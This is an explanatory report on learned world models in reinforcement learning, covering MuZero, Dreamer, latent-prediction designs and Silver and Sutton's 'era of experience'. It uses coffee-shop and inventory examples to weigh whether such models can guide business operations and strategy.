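# Model-based reinforcement learning beyond games: learned world models, open-ended settings and business strategy

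## What a learned world model is and what makes a setting open-ended

Model-based reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to decide what to do. The learned predictor is called a world model. As in all reinforcement learning, the program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number that scores each result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents with world models have mastered board games and video games without being told the rules. Researchers disagree about whether the method carries over to settings such as business strategy, where the rules, the options and other people's reactions are all partly unknown.

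### The reinforcement learning loop

Suppose a shop sells coffee beans and sets one price every Monday. Its state is whether it has many regular customers or few. Its action is to set a high price or a low one, and its reward is the profit it makes that week. A high price drives regulars away and a low one brings them back, so the state may have changed by the next Monday, when the shop sets a price again.

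| Regulars this week | Price | Average profit | Chance of many regulars next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | High | $1,000 | 50% |
| Many | Low | $700 | 90% |
| Few | High | $400 | 10% |
| Few | Low | $300 | 50% |

The last column gives the dynamics, the rules by which the environment changes in response to actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a dollar next week is worth 90 cents today.

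The high price earns more in any single week. But for a shop that starts with many regulars, always charging the high price has a value of about $5,781, compared with $6,438 for always charging the low price. The best policy, worth $6,850, is to charge the high price when the shop has many regulars and the low price when it has few. An agent with a discount factor of zero would never find this policy because it counts only the current week's earnings. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such an agent completely "myopic".

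The table is a small Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, p(s₀), γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R gives the reward, p(s₀) gives the probabilities of the starting states, and γ is the discount factor. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can include the relevant past. If customers remember last month's prices, the shop can add those prices to the state.

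A real shopkeeper, though, can see the shop's takings but not how many of its customers are regulars. This is called partial observability. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) models it by adding a set of observations O and a probability p(o | s) of seeing observation o in state s. The agent must now act on its history of observations and actions, h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), so its policy becomes π(a | h). If it knows the dynamics, it can condense that history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how to update the belief in two steps. The agent predicts the new state from the old belief and the action, then corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule when the observation arrives.

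Suppose the shop was sure it had many regulars and charged the high price. It then predicts a 50% chance of having many regulars the following week. Suppose also that takings are good in 80% of weeks with many regulars and 30% of weeks with few (a street fair can fill the shop with strangers). After a good week, the probability of many regulars rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. With two states, this calculation takes one line. For problems of realistic size, Murphy calls the exact solution "wildly intractable", and designers mostly use approximations, such as a neural network that carries forward a running summary of the past.

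### Learning the dynamics and using them

So far the shop has had its table for free. Nobody hands a real shop such a table, and a world model is an estimate of it: a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. In the simplest version, which Moerland and colleagues give as a formula, the agent counts:

T̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σ n(s, a, ·)

Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times state s′ followed action a in state s, and the sum is over all the states that followed. If the shop charged the high price in 20 weeks with many regulars, and 10 of those weeks led to another week with many regulars, the estimate is 10/20. Counting becomes impractical when the state has many features, because the table grows exponentially with their number, so modern systems train a neural network instead. The network often compresses the observations into a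 latent state, a short internal summary, and makes its predictions from that summary. It need not reproduce everything the agent sees. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, predicts only the reward, the value and the policy.

An agent can use a world model to plan each time it has to make a decision. In a week with few regulars, the shop might look two weeks ahead, assuming it will charge the high price in the second week. Charging the high price now has an expected return of 400 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 400) = $814. Charging the low price now has an expected return of 300 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 400) = $930. The shop therefore sets the low price, sees what happens and plans again the following Monday. Searching before every decision is slow, but the owner can change the objective without relearning the dynamics.

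The agent can also practise by running its policy inside the world model. This produces imagined rollouts (sequences of actions and predicted results), and the agent learns from them roughly as it would from real experience. The shop could go through ten thousand imagined weeks overnight and then act on Monday without any search. Finally, the model can be used to test a policy before anyone relies on it, by running the policy in it and adding up the predicted rewards.

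Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, put one world model to all three uses on a real robot arm, in five tasks such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. For planning, the model predicted the results of several candidate movements and the robot carried out the best-scoring one, which raised its success rate by 14%. For practice, they trained the robot's policy on the imagined rollouts that turned out better than expected, and success rose by 38%. This practice took no real attempts, although the researchers had first tuned the world model on 50 real attempts at each task. For testing, they replayed recorded movements inside the model, and its predictions of success had a correlation of 0.87 with the real results.

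Testing policies in a world model is only useful if the model ranks good policies correctly. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight robot policies from the same 300 starting positions in both a conventional simulator and a world model. The world model ranked all eight in the same order as the simulator, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 percentage points on average. A second world model followed the general trend but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which is a serious flaw if the model is used to choose the best policy. Both comparisons treat the simulator's results as correct, so they don't show how accurately either model would predict a physical robot's performance.

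### Learning without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning skips the prediction of what the environment will do and learns directly which actions pay. In Q-learning, a standard method of this type, the shop would keep one number Q(s, a) for each row of its table, an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that state. After each week it would adjust the number for the row it had just used:

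Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one, which combines the profit r just received with the best estimate in the new state s′. The learning rate η sets how far the number moves. After enough weeks, the four numbers settle at values that give the right policy. But they contain no forecast of next week's regulars, and if the owner decided to aim for sales volume instead of profit, the shop would have to learn them again, even though the dynamics would be the same. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) gives this separation of how the world works from what the agent wants as the main reason for learning a world model.

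The other reason to use a world model is that it can help an agent learn more from limited data. Murphy cites a robot hand trained by OpenAI that needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube. A shop that changes its price once a week gets 52 trials a year, so it has good reason to learn more from each one. The drawback is that the model can be wrong, especially in situations for which the agent has no data. For example, it will predict a result for a price of $15 even if the shop has never charged that price.

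Some model-based agents receive the rules instead of learning them. Moerland and colleagues count AlphaZero, the predecessor of MuZero, as model-based even though its designers supplied the rules of Go and chess. The dispute about business is over learned models, because no firm has a set of rules to give an agent.

### Other senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has spread beyond reinforcement learning. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such systems, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI" and sorts current systems by output: renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce a faithful state of the world, and planners produce actions. Text-to-video generators are also called world models. This report uses the term in a sense close to the narrow one that *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues,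 2026) attributes to model-based reinforcement learning: a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. The essential requirement is that the model takes actions as input, so a video generator counts only if a user's or an agent's actions steer what comes next.

In the shop example, suppose the owner has charged the high price in half of the weeks with few regulars. A model trained on the record of regulars without the prices will learn that such weeks lead to many regulars 30% of the time, the average of 10% and 50%. That forecast is correct as long as the owner keeps pricing the same way, but it is useless for choosing the price. Zhu writes that video predictors without actions likewise average over the behaviour in the data, which limits their use for planning, though they can serve as a starting point for training a model that takes actions into account.

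### Four kinds of unknown

To call a setting "unknown" can mean several things, and a method that copes with one of them may fail on another.

In the mildest case, the rules are known but some of their parameters are not. The shop knows that a high price drives away regulars, but not how many. More data reduces this uncertainty, though sometimes slowly, but does not reduce the randomness of any particular week. If the shop starts with no opinion and sees 10 good outcomes in 20 weeks, the true chance of a good outcome could still plausibly be between 30% and 70%. That range is wide enough to change the decision, because at 30% the low price would be the better choice even with many regulars.

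Hidden state is a separate difficulty. Even if the shop knew every number in its table, it would still not know which row it was in. Memory helps it work this out. Moerland and colleagues consider this problem, known as partial observability, inherent in nearly all real-world tasks.

The rules may also change, which researchers call non-stationarity. Suppose a rival opens across the street and the shop's chance of keeping many regulars at the high price falls from 50% to 20%. The shop has records of 20 weeks at that price before the rival opened, 10 of them good, and 10 weeks after, two of them good. If it pools them all, it estimates the chance at 12 in 30, or 40%, which is twice the true figure. The shop could use either of two standard remedies: give old data less weight, or keep several models and switch between them when predictions start to fail. Both leave it with fewer relevant weeks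 to learn from.

Finally, the agent may not know about some of the actions or outcomes that exist, which is called unawareness. The shop's table has two prices but no row for selling beans by subscription, and more weeks of selling at those prices will not add one. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) give the example of a newcomer to a video game who thinks that only the arrow keys matter when the game also responds to eye movements. They add an "explore" action to the MDP that may reveal a new action, and prove that if the chance of discovery is too low, the agent can never learn to play near-optimally. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), the agent learns of unforeseen factors from an expert's advice, so it relies on the expert to discover them.

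An agent that learns Go without the rules has only the mildest of these problems. It isn't given the form of the rules, but a flexible neural network reduces this to fitting parameters, and the rules don't change during training. The agent sees the whole board, and the set of possible moves is fixed. Minecraft adds hidden state, since the player sees only what is in front of it. An opponent who changes tactics introduces a kind of non-stationarity into a game, but can't add a new type of piece.

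A firm faces all four unknowns at once. It has to estimate how customers respond to prices, it cannot observe their loyalty, its rivals and market keep changing, and it may not have thought of its most valuable option. Zidan and colleagues name non-stationarity as a fundamental bottleneck for world models in business and finance, along with identifiability (whether the data can determine the model) and reflexivity (people's beliefs about a market changing the market). A setting is open-ended when its rules change while the agent is learning them and the agent's list of actions and outcomes is incomplete.

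There are four main views on whether learned world models can handle such settings. The first is that planning in a learned model is a general method, and that running a firm is a harder case of a problem the method has already solved in games. The second is that learned models suit operational decisions, which a firm makes often and whose results it can measure, but not whole strategies. The third is that language models, trained on much of what people have written, will supply the knowledge of the world that a firm's own records lack. The fourth is that strategy depends on what past data do not contain, so fitting those data more closely does not help a firm find a good strategy.

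## First view: planning in a learned model is a general method

The best-known algorithms for learning a world model need only observations, actions and a reward, all of which a firm can supply. Supporters of the first view see no reason to limit the method to games, where researchers developed it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had wider uses in mind when they introduced MuZero. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, they pointed out that earlier planning programs relied on the rules of a game or an accurate simulator, which ruled out direct use in robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants. When *Nature* published the work a year later, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) wrote in *MuZero* that they hoped its ideas would help in "messy real-world environments where the 'rules of the game' are not known".

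David Silver, who led the team, is the view's most prominent advocate. Others are Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning; Danijar Hafner, who invented the Dreamer family of algorithms; and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. The four differ over what a world model should predict and where its training data should come from, but all want agents that learn how the world responds to their actions.

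### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind arrived at MuZero by giving successive programs less prior knowledge. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from records of human games (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019). AlphaZero learned without human games, by playing against itself, and MuZero also learned without being given the rules.

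| Program | Games | Human games to learn from | Rules for looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Go, chess, shogi | No | Yes |
| MuZero (2019) | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | No | No |

When AlphaZero looked ahead, it used the rules of the game to determine the position after each imagined move, the moves available from there, and whether the game had ended. MuZero uses one learned model for all three. It still receives a list of the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the positions it imagines, so it can consider illegal moves when it looks ahead. In practice it soon stops doing so, because those moves never occur in the games it trains on.

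The rules were still part of MuZero's training. A game program enforced them and returned the winner or the score, and MuZero could play against itself for as long as DeepMind kept the computers running, but it couldn't use that program to look ahead. The coffee shop would be in a similar position if it lost its table of profits and probabilities but kept its fixed list of prices, its weekly profit figure and an unlimited number of weeks in which to try the prices.

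### How MuZero plans

MuZero's model consists of three functions, which are neural networks that train together. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy, in the form of a probability for each action, and a value:

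s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscripts give the number of imagined steps from the present. In the shop, h would take past prices and takings as input. Given a price, g would predict the week's profit and the situation that follows, and f would output an estimate of all later profit and a suggested price to try next. Only h uses real observations, and everything after that happens inside the model.

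To choose an action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of predicted futures one branch at a time. Suppose it is comparing actions A and B. The model predicts that A gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 2, while B gives no reward but leads to a state with a value of 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, A scores 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B scores 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the search explores B further.

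The search applies g again, from the state that follows B. Suppose the most promising next action brings no reward and leads to a state with a value of 2. Discounted to the present, this path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The search averages this with B's earlier score, (3.6 + 1.62) / 2 = 2.61, which puts B behind A. The next simulation will therefore explore A further if the policy rates the two actions as equally likely.

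In general, each simulation follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average score of the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability that the policy assigns to the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total for all actions in that state. C is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus that is larger for actions the policy makes more probable and shrinks as the search tries them more often. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games. MuZero then picks a real action, favouring those that the search visited most often, observes the result and starts a new search.

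### How MuZero learns

For training, the system takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model alongside it for five steps, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares the model's three predictions with three targets. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, adds up the errors:

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

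Here u is the reward the agent received. The value target z is the final result in a board game. In Atari, it is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them. The policy target π is the distribution of visits from the tree search. Training on it teaches the policy to favour immediately the moves that the search found only after many simulations, so the next search starts from a better policy. The last term penalizes large network parameters θ.

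No term in this loss compares the latent state with the board or the screen, so the model may discard whatever does not help with those three predictions. In DeepMind's announcement, Schrittwieser and colleagues illustrated this by saying that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops. Silver told Kahn (2020), in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I.*, that the system may invent an "internal fiction about how the world works" as long as its results match reality. Supporters of the first view think this matters a great deal for business, because nobody could build a full model of a market and, on this argument, a firm doesn't need one.

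However, a model that keeps only what helps to predict profit may lack the information needed to predict sales volume. The owner would then have to retrain it to switch objectives.

### What MuZero achieved

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero with less computation per position searched, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of human testers' scores. R2D2, the best earlier program, was model-free and had reached 1,921%. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searched old games again with its latest model. With 200 million frames of play per game, it reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best model-free program with the same amount of data.

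Those scores are several years old, and two experiments in the same paper are now more informative. In one, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, but kept the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, this model-free version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This is good evidence that the planning itself helped, though it comes from a single game.

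They also let the trained program search for longer. In Go, the learned model was as useful as a perfect simulator even in searches a hundred times longer than those in training. In the Atari games, longer searches helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggested that the model was less accurate in these games. If so, extra computing power helps most when the learned model is already accurate, and a firm with a rough model of its market would gain little from longer searches.

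### Dreamer

Dreamer trains inside its world model, much as the shop could run through thousands of imagined weeks overnight. Hafner and his co-authors introduced it in *Dream to Control*, the earliest of four Dreamer papers that GetPodcast lists beside an interview with him. The later versions are best known for their results in Minecraft.

The latent state has two parts. A memory m carries information forward from one step to the next, and a variable z describes the current moment. At each step, a recurrent network (one that feeds its own output back in) updates the memory:

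mₜ = F(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The model then computes two probability distributions for z, which let it represent chance. One is a prediction from the memory alone, and the other also uses the real observation. When the shop charges the high price in a week with many regulars, half of the model's rollouts can have many regulars the next week and the other half few. The dynamics function in the original MuZero, by contrast, is deterministic and returns a single next state for each action.

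In simplified form, the world model's loss is

L = −log p(oₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − log p(rₜ | mₜ, zₜ) + β KL[ q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | mₜ) ]

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is small when the model can rebuild the observation, such as the image on the screen, from its latent state. The second does the same for the reward. The third measures how far q, the informed version of z, is from the guess p. Training brings q and p closer together, and once p is a good guess, the model can run without observations.

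Practice starts from latent states that the agent reached in its recorded experience. A network called the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state and reward, and the actor chooses again, typically for about 15 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. It supplies what the short rollout leaves out, namely all the reward that would come after the last step. Working backwards through the rollout, the algorithm calculates a return for each imagined step:

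Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight to give the critic's estimate of the next state's value and how much to give the rest of the imagined rollout. The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to high returns. In the real environment, the actor picks an action without any search.

Dreamer can learn from reconstructing its observations at every step, even when rewards are rare. That would help in a firm where the payoff from a decision takes a year to appear. But much of an observation may be irrelevant to the decision, and reconstructing it still uses some of the model's capacity.

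### Predicting in latent space

LeCun's answer to this problem is to predict a summary of the next observation and never rebuild the observation itself. He calls the design a joint-embedding predictive architecture. An encoder E turns each observation into a latent state, and a predictor P takes the present latent state and an action and predicts the next one. In its simplest form, the loss is the distance between the prediction and the encoder's summary of what really came next:

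L = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose the coffee shop points a camera at its counter. Dreamer's loss favours a model that can redraw the whole picture, including the pattern on a customer's coat. MuZero's loss favours a model that keeps whatever helps predict profit and choose prices. A latent predictor would keep features it can predict from one picture to the next, such as the length of the queue, and could leave out the coat. It learns these features without a reward, so it can train on large amounts of video before anyone sets a goal.

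However, the easiest summary to predict is one that never changes. An encoder that turned every picture into a row of zeros would reduce the loss to zero, but the model would be useless. Designers guard against this in several ways, such as penalizing summaries that vary too little.

Even when this works, predictability is a poor guide to importance. A rare event that would ruin the shop is hard to foresee, so training does little to make the encoder keep the faint signs of it. Schrittwieser and colleagues made the related argument that models which reconstruct observations or predict future latent states use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. None of the three designs is clearly best for business data. MuZero's design suits a firm with a settled objective and frequent rewards, while the other two make better use of records without rewards.

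LeCun and Hafner are now building companies around world models, and both have started with the physical world. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to the news site Daily AI Bites, which names robotics, healthcare and industry as the areas where such models would matter most. Hafner describes his company, Embo, as "building the brain for general robots". The physics that machines obey doesn't change, so these companies will test whether the method works beyond games, but not whether it works against competitors.

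### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) states the first view most broadly. Silver and Sutton argue that an AI system that learns from human data can't go far beyond what people already know. They argue that human judges who reward its answers impose a similar limit, because they will mark down a good strategy if they don't see its merits. They write that an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that only contact with the real world could have corrected it.

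Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards, which they call grounded rewards, would come from measurements of the world such as profit, sales or income. The agent would plan with a world model that predicts the effects of its actions. Because it would keep learning, it could correct the model whenever a prediction failed. They give the example of a health assistant that predicts how recommending a local gym would affect a user's sleep and heart rate.

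Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents that mastered games "did not leap the gap" to reality. Games are closed problems with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that are hard to define. They propose a reward function that can learn. A neural network would combine measurements into a single score based on what the user wants, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination over time. A firm could start with profit as the reward, notice that the agent was raising it by neglecting customer service, and have the network give complaints more weight. This helps with a badly chosen objective but doesn't make results arrive any sooner. Silver and Sutton note that real-world trials take time, however good the AI is.

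Both men have since founded companies. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that Silver was setting up Ineffable Intelligence in London. By September it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion and taken on six "cofounders", Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run its reinforcement learning. Oh co-wrote the paper on value prediction networks, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. In the 2026 interview *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says he hopes for a system that discovers "new forms of science or technology or government or economics" for itself.

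Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, defend the "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, this hypothesis holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations.

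Silver appears to have taken a different route. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in Ineffable, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Ineffable's agent will learn without human examples in "a world built to teach it". In a built world, an agent can gain a century of experience in a day. But preparing an agent for business this way would require somebody to build a convincing market, with customers and rivals. Sutton's approach avoids that task, but a firm that followed it would have to pay for the mistakes its agent made while learning.

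### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals over several steps must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers never built one in. The theorem is a reply to some researchers' long-standing doubt that agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that an agent can respond to it directly.

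They consider an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state can lead to every other. Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach state X, then take action Y", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can recover the transition probabilities with an error of at most

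|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability.

In the proof, a researcher offers the agent bets. Suppose the researcher wants to know what an agent running the coffee shop expects after a high price in a week with many regulars. The researcher sets a goal that requires the agent to be in that situation and charge the high price 20 times. If the agent's first action is to charge the low price, it succeeds when at most 9 of the 20 trials lead to another week with many regulars. If its first action is to charge the high price, it succeeds when 10 or more do. A competent agent starts with the action that gives it the better chance. The researcher repeats the test with other cut-offs and notes where the agent switches. If the true probability is 50%, a perfect agent switches when the cut-off passes 10 out of 20, so the researcher can work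 out the number in the table from the agent's choices.

For the same 50% chance and a failure rate of 10%, the formula guarantees an error of no more than 24 percentage points at depth 11 and 7.5 points at depth 101. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. The guarantee is less informative for rare events. If the true probability is 1%, the formula still allows an error of about 1.5 points at depth 101, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the event as impossible.

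The result also doesn't hold for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfectly competent agent of this kind may contain no information about the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which controls the temperature by switching the heating on and off without predicting anything.

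Two researchers have since relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they see only in part. Nayebi requires good performance only on average over a set of test tasks. He also shows that under partial observability even a very capable agent may be wrong about the hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same observations. In the shop, the agent would have to know how a price affects future takings, but could be mistaken about why customers stay loyal.

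The theorem strengthens the first view against Brooks because it implies, under its assumptions, that an agent able to pursue many long-term goals in a firm would have a model of how the firm's environment responds. But it applies equally to model-free agents, which would contain the model implicitly, so it gives no reason to prefer MuZero's design or Dreamer's. Richens and colleagues also assume a capable agent, and leave open whether any learning algorithm could learn such a model from the data a firm has.

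### What would have to be true of a firm

For the first view to carry over, a firm would need to resemble these environments in several respects, including the amount of experience available. In the smaller of the two Atari tests, MuZero Reanalyze had 200 million frames for each game, or 50 million decisions at one every four frames. A shop that sets one price a week would need about 960,000 years to make as many, and a chain of 1,000 shops would need 960 years. Simple problems require much less data, and an agent could learn the shop's two-state table from a few hundred weeks. But a firm whose situation is complicated enough to need a neural network also needs far more data than that.

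The reward would have to arrive soon enough to learn from. Value estimates can help when rewards are delayed, as in Dreamer, where a critic estimates the reward beyond the end of a rollout. But the critic learns from outcomes, and a firm that makes one major acquisition every five years has very few of them.

Mistakes would also have to be reversible. MuZero could lose any number of games and start again, and Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A bankrupt firm can't return to its earlier state. An agent can avoid that risk by staying close to what the firm already does, but then it learns little about anything else.

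The dynamics would have to stay the same for longer than the agent takes to learn them. The kind of continual learning Sutton proposes relaxes this condition but does not remove it. If a rival changes its prices every month and the agent needs a year of data to work out the effect, the agent's model will always be out of date.

Finally, the best action would have to be on the agent's list. MuZero learned to ignore moves that never occurred in its training games, which did no harm because those moves were illegal. An agent trained on a firm's records might likewise learn to ignore subscriptions, but only because the firm had never sold one. A retailer that adjusts thousands of prices every day comes fairly close to meeting all five conditions, while a firm deciding whether to enter a new country meets hardly any.

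## Second view: learned models suit operational decisions, not whole strategies

Alibaba uses reinforcement learning to decide how much stock to order for every product it sells on Tmall, its online store. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses it across Brazil to decide when to match drivers with passengers. Supporters of the second view think the method suits decisions like these. They expect it to work when a decision repeats often, the firm can soon score the result, and the result depends mainly on exogenous factors, which the agent's actions do not change. Stock orders nearly meet all three conditions, unlike a decision to enter a new country.

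A change in how Amazon buys stock takes weeks to affect revenue, according to *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), because vendors have to ship the goods and customers have to buy them. That is still soon enough for several rounds of learning a year, on thousands of products at once. The condition about exogenous factors matters most, because when it holds, a firm can use old records to test policies it has never tried.

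### Replaying the past

Suppose the coffee shop also sells sandwiches, which it throws away at closing time. Each costs $3 and sells for $5. Over three days the shop orders 120 a day, turns no customer away, and sees demand of 80, 120 and 100. If it had ordered 100 a day, it would have sold 80, 100 and 100, taken $1,400 and paid $900, for a profit of $500. The same calculation gives $480 for ordering 80 a day and $420 for ordering 120. The shop has never ordered 80 or 100, but it can work out the profit for both because the number of people who want a sandwich does not depend on how many are in the fridge. It could not do the same for the price of its coffee beans, since the price affects how many regulars come back.

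*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) sets out the general case:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ)

Here ξ is the exogenous input, such as demand, and the functions f and r are known. For goods that don't spoil, f computes tomorrow's stock as today's stock plus deliveries minus sales. The firm does not know how ξ will behave, but it can test any policy on the real sequences of ξ in its records, without learning a world model. It also doesn't have to experiment with orders that look bad, because it learns the same about demand whatever it orders, as long as it doesn't sell out. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that, in one class of these problems, an agent that never explores can still learn at a near-optimal rate.

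How far can a firm trust such a replay? Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, answer with a bound. If the demands for different products are independent, then with probability 1 − δ the error for every policy is at most

|J(θ) − Ĵ(θ)| ≤ T(Rmax − Rmin) √( ln(2|Θ|/δ) / (2|A|) )

J is the true average reward per product under policy θ over T periods, and Ĵ is the estimate from the replay. Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a period, |Θ| is the number of policies under comparison and |A| is the number of products. With 10,000 products, 1,000 policies and δ = 5%, the error is at most 2.3% of the range of possible total rewards. Comparing a million policies raises this only to 3.0%. With a single product, the bound is 230%, which is wider than the range itself and so guarantees nothing. A firm's overall strategy is closer to the single-product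 case, because the firm has only one history to replay. The assumption that products are independent is also optimistic for a retailer, because a recession lowers demand for many of them at once.

### Where replay goes wrong

The sandwich calculation used true demand. If the shop had instead ordered 80 a day, it would have sold out every day, and its till would show sales of 80, 80 and 80. If it replayed those sales as though they were demand, 80 would look like the best order. The shop would go on ordering 80 and never collect the evidence that this was a mistake.

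Orders may also affect demand. Suppose every customer who finds the fridge empty stays away the next day. After an order of 80, the fridge is empty for 40 customers on the second day, so demand on the third day falls from 100 to 60.

| Daily order | Replay of true demand | Replay of sales recorded while ordering 80 | Actual profit if disappointed customers stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $480 | $480 | $380 |
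| 100 | $500 | $300 | $400 |
| 120 | $420 | $120 | $420 |

Each column has a different winner. An online retailer can do something about missing demand because it can count the people who look at a sold-out product. Madeka and colleagues add the expected purchases from those visits to the recorded sales:

estimated demand = sales + C × page views while out of stock

C is the share of page views that normally lead to a purchase. If a product sells 80 units, then gets 400 views after selling out, and C is 10%, the estimated demand is 120 units. This assumes that people who look at a sold-out product are as keen to buy as everyone else. Any error in the estimate adds to the error of the replay.

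No such correction exists for customers who stay away. The firm would need a model of how they respond to empty shelves, which it could learn only from periods when the shelves were empty. Madeka and colleagues also treat Amazon's selling prices as exogenous, arguing that a retailer that matches its competitors' prices does not set its own. That holds only if the competitors do not react to what Amazon does.

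### Ordering stock

Amazon's 2022 system had the cleanest test, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Madeka and colleagues describe their method as model-based reinforcement learning, although the part of the model that responds to actions, the stock accounting, was known in advance. They had to estimate the missing demand and the time vendors take to deliver. The training program ran a policy through recorded demand, calculated how a small change in each policy parameter would have changed total profit, and adjusted the parameters to increase it.

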